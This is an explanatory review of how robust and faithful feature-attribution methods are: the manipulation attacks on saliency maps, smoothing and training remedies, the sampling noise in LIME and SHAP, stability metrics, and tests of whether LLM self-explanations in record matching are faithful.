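Ghorbani and colleagues altered heat maps without aiming for a particular new map. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) chose the new map in advance. They changed a photograph of a dog so slightly that the difference is hard to see, but its explanation then looked like that of a cat photograph. The network still recognised the dog with almost the same probability. In another example, the new heat map was a line of text stating that the explanation was manipulated.

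### The attack

Let h(x) be the explanation of a picture x, and g(x) the network's outputs for all the classes. The attacker picks a target map hᵗ, starts from the dog, and searches for a picture x_adv that minimises

L = ‖h(x_adv) − hᵗ‖² + γ · ‖g(x_adv) − g(x)‖²

The first term measures how far the new map is from the target. The second measures how much the outputs have changed, and γ sets its weight. For most methods, the search took 1,500 small steps. As in the earlier attack, the researchers replaced the network's ReLUs with smooth units during the search and then tested the result on the original network.

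Ghorbani and colleagues had required only that the label stay the same. The probability of "dog" could therefore fall from 99% to 40%, and a changed map might reflect whatever lowered that probability. Dombrowski and colleagues object that if the output changes, one cannot tell whether the explanation or the network is vulnerable. Their loss penalises changes in the output for every class, which largely removes the problem.

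They attacked six explanation methods on VGG-16, a network already trained on ImageNet: the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP and PatternAttribution. They used the same 100 randomly selected pictures for each method, and each picture's target was the map of another random picture. The new maps correlated with their targets at roughly 0.7 to 0.9, while the altered pictures correlated with the originals at about 0.99 or more.

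Every picture kept its label. The median distance between the old and new class probabilities was around 0.001, and no single probability can change by more than that distance. A 90% probability of "dog" would therefore typically change by no more than a few tenths of a percentage point. The researchers got comparable results with three other networks (ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121) and also manipulated LRP maps of CIFAR-10 pictures.

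An ordinary photograph of a dog would not produce a cat-shaped map by accident. The attacker needs full access to the network and the explanation method, and a motive. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) suggest that people could alter their own input to make a decision about them seem to rest on features the law forbids using.

An explanation that changes while the outputs stay constant may still be correct. The gradient at the altered picture is the exact slope at that point, just as both gradients of max(x₁, x₂) were correct at two points with equal outputs. But if altering a photograph can make its gradient resemble almost any picture, a dog-shaped map is weak evidence that the network relies on the dog, at least when someone else supplied the photograph.

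### The surface of equal output

On a hiking map, a contour line joins points of equal height, and the steepest way up is always at right angles to it. A hiker who follows the line stays at the same height, but the steepest way up turns as the line bends, and around a tight bend it can reverse within a few steps.

A photograph with d colour values is a point in a space of d dimensions. Now let g(x) stand for the output of the winning class alone. All the pictures with the same output c form a surface

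S = {p : g(p) = c}

and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to it. An attack that keeps the output constant moves along this surface. If the gradient map changes completely over a short distance, the surface must bend sharply somewhere on the way.

Dombrowski and colleagues scale the gradient to length 1, which leaves the relative importance of the pixels unchanged:

n(x) = ∇g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖

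This is the surface's unit normal, and curvature is the rate at which it turns. A surface in d dimensions has d − 1 principal curvatures, one for each of d − 1 perpendicular directions along it. Let λ_max be the one with the largest absolute value near the picture. Then for two pictures p and p₀ on the same surface,

‖n(p) − n(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ_max| · d_S(p, p₀)

where d_S is the length of the shortest path between them along the surface. A circle shows how this works. The function x₁² + x₂² has circular contours, and a circle of radius r has curvature 1/r. With r = 0.1, the curvature is 10, and a walk of 0.31 takes one halfway round and reverses the normal. The difference between the two normals is then 2, within the theorem's limit of 3.1.

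The distance runs along the surface, not straight through the space. Two pictures can be almost identical while the path between them winds a long way, in which case the theorem permits very different maps even if the curvature is moderate. It also requires exactly equal outputs. The 2020 paper gives a more convenient version for the unscaled gradient:

‖∇g(x) − ∇g(x_adv)‖ ≤ H* · ‖x − x_adv‖

H* is the largest norm of the Hessian anywhere. This result allows the outputs to differ slightly and uses ordinary Euclidean distance. Both results apply only to the gradient. The attack also worked on LRP, guided backpropagation and PatternAttribution, for which there is no such theorem.

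### Kinks in ReLU networks

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its surfaces of equal output consist of flat pieces that meet at sharp edges. For max(x₁, x₂), the contour with output 1 consists of two rays that meet at a right angle at (1, 1). The normal jumps from (1, 0) on one side of this corner to (0, 1) on the other, so the curvature there is infinite and the theorem sets no limit.

Softplus is a rounded version of ReLU:

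softplus_β(x) = (1/β) · ln(1 + e^(βx))

Softplus is almost the same as ReLU when β is large, and bends gradually when β is small. Since max(x₁, x₂) equals x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), replacing ReLU with softplus rounds the corner of the maximum. The table shows the result at two points on either side of the corner.

| Function | Output at both points | Gradient at (1.00, 0.99) | Gradient at (0.99, 1.00) |
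|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.00 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Softplus, β = 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 and 0.00 | 0.00 and 1.00 |
| Softplus, β = 100 | 1.00 | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.27 and 0.73 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 1.06 | 0.52 and 0.48 | 0.48 and 0.52 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 1.69 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 |

For a whole network of softplus units, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that

|λ_max| ≤ β · C

The supplement to *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* derives this from the network's second derivatives. The second derivative of a single softplus unit is proportional to β, and those of the whole network cannot exceed β times a number that depends on the sizes of the weights. The curvature of the surface is the second derivative along it divided by the length of the gradient, so the proof must also assume a minimum gradient length. Adding up how much the gradient turns along the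 path then gives the limit on the change in the map.

Halving β halves this limit if the weights stay the same, but it may not halve the change an attacker can achieve, which may already have been far below the limit.

### Smoothing the explanation

The simplest remedy is to copy the network, replace the copy's ReLUs with softplus units, and compute the explanation from the copy. This leaves the original network's predictions unchanged. Dombrowski and colleagues call this β-smoothing and find that a β of about 1 works well. As they lowered β, the manipulated maps stopped resembling the target and resembled the original maps again.

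SmoothGrad had a similar effect, but it needs a separate gradient for each noisy copy of the picture, typically 10 to 50, while β-smoothing needs only one gradient. Dombrowski and colleagues connect the two methods with a theorem about a single neuron, ReLU(w·x). Averaging its gradient over a certain bell-shaped noise gives the gradient of a softplus neuron. The proof treats the noise along w as if it had the same distribution as the noise in each pixel, which is only approximately true when w involves several pixels. For deep networks, they report only that the two methods produce similar-looking maps.

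An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly. In 100 such attacks, the two smoothed versions of the gradient were about equally robust, and both were much more robust than the plain gradient. However, most attacks on β-smoothed maps ran for 500 steps or fewer, compared with 1,500 for most attacks on ordinary maps. Smoother maps may need fewer steps to attack, but longer attacks might also be more effective than these results suggest.

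### Does a smoothed map describe the original network?

Smoothing can give a wrong answer even where the original gradient was already stable. At the point (1, 0), max(x₁, x₂) is far from its corner, and its gradient is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The softplus version with β = 1 gives 0.73 and 0.27. An engineer would conclude that a small change in x₂ affects the output, although it has no effect in the original function.

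In a deep network the copy can differ much more. For example, a trained ResNet-50 did no better than guessing after Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced its units with smoother ones. This doesn't affect the predictions a user gets if the original network still makes them, but it is hard to see why the slopes of a network that cannot recognise anything should explain one that can.

Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) identify a likely reason in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*. At 0, ReLU is 0 but softplus is ln(2)/β, and the excess grows from layer to layer. A chain of n softplus units turns an input of 0 into ln(n + 1)/β, which is 3.9 for 50 layers with β = 1. Their "centred" softplus subtracts ln(2)/β from each unit's output, so 0 stays 0 through any number of layers.

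The smoothed maps of VGG-16 carried information about the original network. Dombrowski and colleagues set the highest-scored pixels of ImageNet pictures to zero, a few at a time, and recorded the network's accuracy. Accuracy fell faster when they scored the pixels with β-smoothed maps or SmoothGrad than when they used the plain gradient. This tests large changes, for which the exact slope at one point may be a poor guide. But Kiourti and colleagues found that SmoothGrad had the lowest fidelity of the methods they compared, so the benefit of smoothing may depend on the network and the test.

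SmoothGrad does at least have a precise meaning, because the average of the slopes is the slope of the average:

average of ∇f(x + ε) = ∇(average of f(x + ε))

With its signs kept, SmoothGrad therefore estimates the gradient of a smoothed model, whose output is the original model's output averaged over nearby pictures. Provided the reader knows how much noise was added, the map gives accurate information about the original model's average behaviour around the picture, but not about its behaviour at the picture itself.

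This no longer holds if one averages the absolute values of the slopes. For f(x) = |x| at x = 0, the noisy slopes are −1 and 1 equally often. Their average is 0, which is the slope of the smoothed function at that point, but the average of their absolute values is 1.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, try to measure what smoothing removes. They argue that the speckle in a plain gradient map is not noise in the ordinary sense. It comes from the network's own reliance on fine detail, so removing it discards something true. Their measure is the expected frequency of a map,

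EF = ∫ ω · S(ω) dω

where S(ω) is the strength of the pattern at spatial frequency ω. Broad patches have low frequencies and pixel-sized speckle has high ones. The "explanation gap" is the difference in EF between the original's map and the smoothed one.

A large gap shows that the smoothing has removed a lot of detail. A small gap is less informative, because two maps can have the same EF and mark different places. The gap between the map of a dog and the map of a cat might well be zero.

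### Training smoother networks

The gap disappears if the network that makes the predictions is itself smooth, because the explanation then describes that network and not a substitute. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues trained networks with softened ReLUs from the start, and the plain gradient maps became less speckled as the softening increased. This requires choosing softened ReLUs before training, so it doesn't help a hospital that wants to audit a classifier it already uses.

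Dombrowski and colleagues tried three such measures in 2020: softplus units, weight decay, and a penalty on the Hessian. Computing the full Hessian would take one backward pass per colour value, so they estimated its size from random directions. They trained well over 100 versions of a small network on CIFAR-10 and added random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the input range to the test pictures. Using all three measures instead of none raised the correlation between the maps before and after the noise from 0.32 to 0.73 for the plain gradient, and from 0.53 to 0.82 for integrated gradients.

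Moderate settings caused little loss of accuracy, and some weight decay improved it, but strong settings of any of the three lowered it. The main comparisons used random noise, so they don't show how well these networks would resist a targeted attack like the one on the dog.

Srinivas and colleagues pointed out that a small Hessian can be misleading, because dividing a network's output by ten also divides its Hessian by ten but leaves the pattern of every gradient map unchanged. They therefore divided the Hessian's size by the length of the gradient, a normalisation that also follows from the geometry of the surface. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, this normalised curvature fell from 271 to 70 when they used centred softplus and limited how much each layer could amplify its input. It fell to 25 when they also penalised large gradients. Accuracy stayed at about 77%. Under random noise, the gradients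 of the low-curvature networks changed roughly a tenth as much as those of the standard network.

In their own comparison, however, plain softplus with weight decay, one of the combinations from 2020, also reached a curvature of 70 with 77% accuracy, and it trained as fast as a standard network. The new design took 1.6 times as long to train, or 3.5 times with the gradient penalty, and only the version with the penalty was clearly better than the older method.

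Another option, adversarial training, takes more computation. It trains the network on pictures altered to cause mistakes, so that small changes no longer affect the prediction. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) found in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* that it made gradient maps more stable when they added noise to the picture. But it lowered accuracy on ordinary Imagenette pictures from 96.3% to 70.8%. It also made the maps less stable relative to the change in the network's output. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothes, this measure of instability rose from 11.0 to 13.1 for gradient maps.

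Some of that rise may occur because adversarial training makes the outputs change less, and dividing by a smaller change gives a larger ratio. Bhusal and colleagues added a block that blurs the network's internal feature maps, which brought the ratio back down to 11.8. On CIFAR-10 the block made almost no difference (2.55 to 2.54), and on Imagenette it reduced accuracy further, to 66.6%. In a study with 65 participants, people rated the maps from the blurred networks as more sufficient and trustworthy. These ratings reflect how the maps look, and people would probably also have trusted a convincing fake map.

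### Larger steps in training

The 2026 work by Mehrpanah and colleagues needs no penalty and no new units, only a larger learning rate. The idea is easiest to see with a single weight w and a loss of ½aw², where a is the curvature. Each training step with learning rate η changes the weight to

w − ηaw = (1 − ηa) · w

The distance to the minimum shrinks only if the curvature a is less than 2/η, where η is the learning rate. If a is larger, each step overshoots by more than the last. With a learning rate of 0.01, training can settle in a valley with a curvature of up to 200, but with 0.1 the limit is 20, so training with larger steps can settle only in flatter valleys.

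That is curvature with respect to the weights, but the stability of a gradient map depends on curvature with respect to the picture. Mehrpanah and colleagues link the two with a known inequality that implies a network insensitive to its weights cannot be very sensitive to its input. Their argument assumes that training is nearly finished and that a certain ratio between signal and sensitivity inside the network does not fall as the learning rate rises. They checked the second assumption only on a small network for handwritten digits.

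The table compares the remedies on Imagenette, with the sensitivity of the gradient map again on the scale from 0 to 2.

| Training | ResNet-50: accuracy | ResNet-50: sensitivity | Vision transformer: accuracy | Vision transformer: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Larger learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Penalty on the gradient | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
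| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Smoother units from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Smoother units after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |

The penalty on the gradient works about as well as the larger learning rate but makes training take about four times as long. Using a large learning rate in every layer made the transformer's training unstable, so the researchers used a rate ten times smaller for its final layer.

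The gain in accuracy is probably due partly to a weak baseline. The researchers deliberately set the ordinary learning rate low so that every method could train with it, and they stopped training once the loss reached a fixed level. Bhusal and colleagues got 96.3% accuracy from an ordinary ResNet on the same dataset. An engineer who has already tuned the learning rate for accuracy may already have part of the benefit.

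The results on other data are less consistent. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the larger learning rate reduced the sensitivity of the gradient from 0.35 to 0.24. Adversarial training lowered it more, to 0.18, but the penalty on the gradient raised it to 0.57. For a small transformer on STL10, a dataset with few labelled pictures, the larger learning rate reduced sensitivity only slightly, from 0.69 to 0.65.

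Maps made from a transformer's attention weights, which show how strongly each part of the picture draws on the others, became more sensitive with the larger learning rate instead of less. On Imagenette, the sensitivity of two common versions rose from 0.12 to 0.35 and from 0.19 to 0.40. Attention weights have to add up to 1, and the ordinary transformer spread them almost evenly over the picture. Its maps therefore showed little, which was the main reason an attacker could barely change them. The larger learning rate concentrated the weights on fewer places, which made the maps easier to read but also easier to change. Removing the requirement that the weights add up to 1 let the larger rate stabilise some of these maps, but it made one kind less stable and ruled out using existing trained transformers.

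## How far LIME and SHAP move on tables and digits

Many users of LIME and SHAP work with tables of customers or patients, and with models such as random forests that have no useful gradient for an attacker to follow. The instability of the explanations can still be measured by trying many nearby inputs. In 2018, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did this with their local Lipschitz estimate, the largest change in the attribution scores per unit of change in the input. They searched with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose each new trial.

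### Searching for the worst neighbour

The first example used two classifiers on data with two features. With a linear classifier, LIME and SHAP gave neighbouring points similar scores. With a small neural network, the scores varied considerably between some neighbours, and LIME's scores often differed from SHAP's.

They then trained random forests on standard tables from the public UCI dataset repository. In the Boston housing data, for example, the search started from a real entry and found an almost identical one with a considerably different explanation. Some of this difference may come from the forest itself, because its output is constant between the thresholds in its trees and jumps when a feature crosses one. If the scores jump by 0.1, two inputs 0.01 apart on opposite sides of the threshold give an estimate of 10, and two inputs 0.001 apart give 100. The estimate then depends largely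 on how close the search gets to the threshold.

They also explained a logistic regression's predictions on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records. The dataset's features are categories, so they compared only real people, about 600 in all. They show the pair whose explanations differed most relative to the difference in their features. Unlike a random forest, a logistic regression has no thresholds, so the model is less likely to be the source of a large difference. But the most extreme pair among hundreds of people doesn't show how common such differences are.

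Adding random noise to handwritten digits barely changed the network's confidence, but it changed some explanations dramatically, especially those from LIME and occlusion. A search around 100 digits for similar images with very different explanations found them for every method. LIME did worst, even though the search had fewer trials for it than for most of the others.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola attribute LIME's instability on images to its use of superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels that share a single score. LIME keeps only a few of these patches. A little noise can change which ones it keeps, and then the score of every pixel in an affected patch changes at once. If a 50-pixel patch with a score of 0.2 drops out, the scores move by a Euclidean distance of 0.2 × √50 ≈ 1.4, compared with 0.2 for a single pixel.

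The search was too slow to run on more than a few large photographs. In one of them, a network recognised a bull mastiff with a probability of 0.7308. The search found a version of the photograph that looks almost the same to a person and in which the network still recognised the dog with a probability of 0.7307, but the new version's saliency map is very different.

### The model, the method and the random sample

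Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola conclude that methods such as LIME, which query the model with altered inputs, are less stable than gradient methods. Their estimate combines three sources of movement, however:

- The model may respond differently to two similar inputs. An accurate explanation should then change too, as the gradient of max(x₁, x₂) does.
- The method may add jumps of its own, as LIME does with superpixels.
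- LIME and most versions of SHAP use random samples, so their scores can change even when the input does not.

The dog's saliency map involves no random sampling, so its change must come from the model or the method. For LIME and SHAP, measuring how much the sampling contributes requires explaining the same input several times. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola don't report such a test. Sampling noise can inflate their estimate because it doesn't shrink as two inputs get closer. If two runs on the same input differ by 0.01, then for two inputs 0.001 apart, the ratio of the change in explanation to the change in input will be about 10, even if the model treats them identically.

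### Explaining the same input twice

*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) measures the sampling noise in LIME by running it repeatedly on one data point and counting how often each feature is among the top few. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) proposes calling LIME stable only if repeated runs give statistically equal explanations.

In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) compared this noise with the effect of a real change. A random forest used American census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and Patel explained 120 of its predictions several times with each method. Between two runs on the same input, the score for age typically moved by 0.09% of the total attribution with KernelSHAP and 0.44% with LIME. The rank correlation between two runs was 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME.

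Patel then rounded people's ages before passing them to the same forest. With three equally wide age groups, everyone under 41 became 29. This typically changed KernelSHAP's score for age by 59 times its noise and LIME's by 3.2 times. With ten groups, KernelSHAP's change was 3.4 times its noise and LIME's was 0.06 times. LIME's change exceeded its noise in two of the six ways of rounding, so someone who compared one LIME run before the rounding with one after would usually have seen mostly noise.

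These results don't show that KernelSHAP is less stable than LIME, because the forest received different ages, which could change its output. Shapley values must add up to the difference between the output and its average, so any change in the output also changes the scores. The three most important features usually stayed the same with both methods.

KernelSHAP's attributions varied little in this experiment, but SHAP has another source of randomness. It fills in missing features from a set of background rows, which users often draw at random from the training data. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) drew 100 new rows for each run, a number common in SHAP's tutorials. In its opening example, a network rejects a loan application with high confidence. One run attributes this mainly to the credit amount, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. Another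 run, with the same network and applicant, attributes it to savings, the current account and credit history.

That example is extreme, but the problem was not rare. On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, two runs disagreed about the most important feature in 43% of comparisons for one neural network. On two much smaller datasets, the most important feature stayed the same in 96% to 97% of runs. The overall distance between the lists of scores was small on every dataset. When two features score 0.051 and 0.049, a tiny change is enough to reverse their order, so the distance can be small even when the explanation a customer receives changes.

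Hwang and colleagues also retrained the models with different random seeds. On the small datasets, retraining generally changed the scores more than new background rows did, but on the large ones the new background rows changed them more.

More samples reduce the noise slowly, because the error of a random average shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Halving the error takes four times as many samples. LIME spends most of its running time querying the model, and *BayLIME* (2020) warns that limiting the queries to save time makes the inconsistency worse. *S-LIME* (2021) uses a statistical test to decide how many samples each explanation needs.

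One can also fix the random seed so that LIME draws the same neighbours each time (*Green LIME*, 2025). The result is then reproducible, but another seed might have given a different one. Replacing the background rows with a few cluster averages, a common shortcut for SHAP, has a similar weakness. Hwang and colleagues found that the averages made runs much more consistent. But for a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed substantially from those obtained with the full training data in 89% of comparisons, versus 6% with randomly drawn rows.

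### A change of units

A method can also give new scores when nothing about the model's behaviour has changed. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, test for this by adding a constant m to every input and correcting the model's constant term to compensate. For a linear model f₁(x) = w·x + b, the corrected model is

f₂(x + m) = w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = f₁(x)

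The two models make the same predictions and have the same gradient, w. Gradient times input, however, changes from wᵢxᵢ to wᵢ(xᵢ + mᵢ).

Converting Celsius to kelvin is a shift of this kind. Suppose a model predicts a shop's electricity use as 100 + 2 × temperature + 5 × opening hours, with the temperature in Celsius. Switching to kelvin adds 273.15 to every temperature and lowers the constant from 100 to −446.3. The table shows the scores for a day at 10°C with eight opening hours, listing temperature first.

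| Unit | Prediction | Gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celsius | 160 | 2 and 5 | 20 and 40 |
| Kelvin | 160 | 2 and 5 | 566 and 40 |

Temperature goes from being half as important as opening hours to 14 times as important. Interventional SHAP scores would not change, because they depend on the distance from the mean, which moves with the data.

Kindermans and colleagues compared two versions of a network for handwritten digits. One received pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0, and both were 98.3% accurate. Their gradient maps were identical, but gradient times input gave different maps for the two versions, as did integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gave the same map for both when the baseline was a black picture, because black also moved from 0 to −1. A shift that added a checkered pattern to every picture changed those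 maps too.

The changed scores are defensible, as with the reversed colour code in the watermark experiment, because a baseline of zero means the freezing point of water in Celsius but absolute zero in kelvin. Integrated gradients pass every version of this test if the user moves the baseline along with the data. But software may use zero by default, and a reader who sees only the scores cannot tell what zero meant.

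### What a smooth model guarantees

For methods that remove features, theory can limit the movement that comes from the model. The limit that Lin and colleagues prove, 2√d · L times the distance between the two inputs, follows in three steps for Shapley values:

1. Suppose the model's output changes by at most L per unit of change in the input. Filling in missing features with a baseline, or with values drawn independently, cannot increase this rate. The same L therefore applies to v(S), the expected output when only the features in S are known.
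2. A Shapley value is an average of differences v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The two terms can move in opposite directions, so each score can change by at most 2L per unit.
3. If all d scores change by that much, the length of the whole change is √d times as large.

For a table with 12 features, the limit is 6.9 · L per unit, far tighter than for a photograph.

For observational Shapley values, the guarantee uses L + 2BM in place of L, where B is the largest possible output and M measures how quickly the likely values of the missing features change as the known ones change. For two standardised, normally distributed features, Lin and colleagues' formula gives an M of about 1.5 at a correlation of 0.9 and about 5 at 0.99. If the model is a classifier that outputs a probability, B is 1, so these correlations add about 3 and 10 to L. Strong correlation between features therefore weakens the guarantee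 even if the model is very smooth.

A random forest has no finite Lipschitz constant L because its output jumps, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the forests that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested. The theorem also assumes that the scores are calculated exactly, so it does not account for sampling noise.

Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, relax the requirement of smoothness everywhere. They ask only that, for two random inputs within a distance r of each other,

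P( |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ ) ≥ 1 − α

A step function shows the advantage. Suppose f jumps from 0 to 1 at x = ½, with x spread evenly between 0 and 1. No finite L holds across the jump, but two random points within 0.01 of each other fall on opposite sides of it only about 0.5% of the time, so the condition holds with L = 0 and α ≈ 0.005.

The "astuteness" of an explanation method is the probability that two nearby inputs get explanations no more than λ times as far apart as the inputs. For SHAP, this probability is provably at least 1 − β when λ = 2√d · L, but β may be larger than α. SHAP also runs the model on inputs with some features removed, and a model that is smooth on real data may not be smooth on those inputs. In experiments, networks trained under a tighter limit on L had more stable explanations.

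Some methods can give very different explanations for similar inputs, however smooth the model is. By default, LIME divides each numerical column of a table into bins before it fits its formula. If one bin ends at age 40, applicants aged 39.9 and 40.1 may get completely different explanations. Two applicants whose features all fall in the same bins get the same explanation if LIME draws a large sample, even if the model treats them differently.

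Khan and colleagues also compared LIME and SHAP on four datasets. LIME had higher astuteness on all four when the model was a neural network, and SHAP had higher astuteness on three when it was a logistic regression. Methods that produce smaller scores tend to rate better on astuteness, as they do on the measure by Kiourti and colleagues. Even so, the reversal is a good reason to distrust any general claim that one method is more stable than the other.

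### Multiplicative Smoothing

Multiplicative Smoothing offers a different kind of guarantee. In *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) reduce an explanation to a set of selected features, such as the quarter of a picture with the highest SHAP scores. They call the selection stable if adding more of the picture doesn't change the predicted class. In one of their examples, a network given only the selected quarter correctly predicts "goldfish" with 96% confidence, but predicts "axolotl" when one more small patch is revealed.

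Their remedy changes the classifier. It makes many copies of the input, keeps each feature in a copy with probability λ, and averages the predictions. An added feature can affect only the copies that keep it, so it changes the average probability of any class by at most λ. The lead of the top class over the runner-up can therefore shrink by at most 2λ per added feature, and the prediction is safe for up to

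r = (probability of the top class − probability of the second) / 2λ

additional features. Xue and colleagues divide each photograph into 64 patches. With λ = 1/8 and a lead of 0.8, r is 3.2, so nobody can change the answer by adding any three patches. Even a lead of 1 would cover only four. The real margin is often much larger, since their attacks sometimes failed until they had added about half of the picture. A similar formula covers the removal of unselected patches from the full picture.

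The guarantee lowers accuracy because the classifier gets only part of the picture in each copy, about an eighth when λ = 1/8. Accuracy fell as λ decreased, most sharply for a ResNet-50 and less for two transformers. In most of the experiments, each prediction also took 64 runs of the model.

The method keeps the predicted class stable but not the scores. SHAP may still select different patches after a small change to the pixels, which is the kind of instability that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measured. Selecting the whole picture also trivially satisfies the definition.

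### Stability metrics from 2026

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ask how far down a ranking one can trust the order of the features. They run the method 50 times on the same input, which gives each feature a distribution of scores p instead of a single number. The separation of two features is

d(p, q) = 1 − ∫ min(p, q) / ∫ max(p, q)

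The separation between two distributions is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they don't overlap. An explanation is k-stable if k is the largest number of top features that are all separated from one another by at least a threshold of 0.9. For two bell-shaped distributions of equal width, a separation of 0.9 requires the average scores to be about 2.7 standard deviations apart.

On four tables, SHAP was generally more stable than LIME by this measure. With a random forest, LIME's k never matched SHAP's on two of the tables, and on the other two it was at least as high for 36% and 16% of the inputs. DiCE, a method based on counterfactual examples, was sometimes hardly better than random scores. But Conti and colleagues used the same background data throughout, and SHAP's scores on the first two tables were almost identical from run to run. Their comparison therefore leaves out the changes in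 background data that Hwang and colleagues found so disruptive.

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose a broader measure, the Explanation Reliability Index:

ERI = 1 / (1 + Δ)

Δ is the average distance between the explanations before and after a small change. The change may be noise in the input, a redundant feature, a retrained model or the next step in a time series. For integrated gradients on CIFAR-10 images, the index was 0.99 under noise but 0.81 with redundant features.

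Their results on other data are hard to interpret. The main table lists values of Δ for brain recordings, movement sensors and electricity demand. One of SHAP's values is negative, which is impossible for a distance. Random scores also have a lower Δ over time than SHAP or integrated gradients on all three datasets, so by this measure random scores are more reliable explanations than either method. MCIR, the method that comes out best, has a Δ of zero by construction. The index also depends on the output's units, as the local Lipschitz estimate does, and switching from dollars to cents can lower the index from 0.99 to 0.50.

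A method that ignored both the model and the input would get perfect results on these metrics. Suppose it gave every applicant the scores 0.5 for income, 0.3 for debt and 0.2 for age. The scores would never change, so the local Lipschitz estimate would be 0 and both ERI and astuteness would be 1. Because the three scores differ, k-stability would also reach its maximum. These metrics compare explanations only with other explanations, so they can't be used to tell whether the scores have anything to do with the model.

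Sengupta and colleagues tested such a constant explanation. It had a perfect ERI, but the features it ranked highest explained none of the variation in a prediction task (R² = 0.00). The features that gradient times input ranked highest explained 87%, although its ERI over time was only 0.21. They conclude that anyone choosing a method by its ERI should also require some evidence that the method's explanations are useful.

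## Record matching by language models

A language model can output attribution scores for its own decisions, because a user can ask for them in the same prompt as the answer. Such a self-explanation costs very little, but the scores may not reflect what the decision depended on. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, tested this on record matching, also called entity resolution, in which a model decides whether two database records describe the same thing. One of their examples is this pair:

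- Model: Nikon D850, Sensor: Full-frame CMOS
- Model: Nikon D750, Sensor: CMOS

These are different cameras, so the right answer is "no". An attribution might give "D850" a score of 0.8, "D750" 0.6 and "Full-frame" 0.1. Attributions can also score whole fields, such as the model or the sensor. A counterfactual explanation might instead be that replacing "D850" with "D750" in the first record would reverse the answer.

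### Stated scores and computed scores

For the self-explanations, the model gave the answer, the scores and a counterfactual in response to a single prompt, which did not specify how to calculate the scores. The model generates the 0.8 for "D850" the same way it generates any other text. Nobody has tested whether its output changes when "D850" is removed from the record.

LEMON, CERTA and MINUN compute explanations by running the matching model on altered records. LEMON is a version of LIME for record matching. CERTA finds a third record that gets the opposite answer when compared with one of the two original records, then copies its values into the other original until the answer flips. A field's score is the estimated probability that changing the field is necessary to flip the answer. MINUN looks for a short series of edits that reverses the answer, and produces only counterfactuals.

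Teofili and colleagues tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on seven public datasets and three artificial ones that the models could not have seen in training. One of the artificial datasets was a stress test with 105 text fields per record. They wrote one prompt with plain instructions, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one with ten worked examples.

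### How the self-explanations did

To measure stability, they ranked the fields by score and compared the rankings from different prompts using Kendall's rank correlation. This is the share of pairs of fields in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. For Claude and Llama it was often between 0 and 0.5, so only 50% to 75% of the pairs were in the same order. ChatGPT-5 averaged about 0.6, which means about 80% of the pairs were in the same order.

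This test differs from the stability metrics for tables and images because the records themselves did not change. Some disagreement may be legitimate, because asking for step-by-step reasoning can change how a model reaches its answer, and the worked examples included explanations that the model could imitate.

To measure faithfulness, the researchers removed the highest-scored 10% of fields or words from every pair, then 20%, and so on up to 90%. At each step they recorded the model's F1, which combines the share of true matches it finds with the share of its claimed matches that are correct. They then measured the area under the curve of F1 against the percentage removed. A smaller area indicates a more faithful explanation, because F1 soon drops sharply if the top-scored features matter to the model. For counterfactuals, they made the suggested change, ran the model again and counted how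 often the answer reversed.

| Measure | Self-explanations | Computed explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, fields (lower is better) | 0.15 to 0.32 | Below 0.1 |
| Faithfulness, words (lower is better) | 0.13 to 0.31 | Below 0.1 |
| Counterfactuals that worked, fields | 63% to 81% | 82% to 100% |
| Counterfactuals that worked, words | Generally lower than computed | 67% to 100% |

The faithfulness measure is flawed because F1 compares the model's answers with the truth rather than with its original answers. Suppose a model wrongly matches two cameras, and removing the top-scored field corrects the mistake. F1 rises, which counts against the explanation even though the explanation identified the field behind the mistake. This matters most where the model is often wrong, as Llama was on a dataset of watches (F1 of 0.59). The paper also gives no result for removing features in random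 order, so it isn't clear how much better than chance the self-explanations were.

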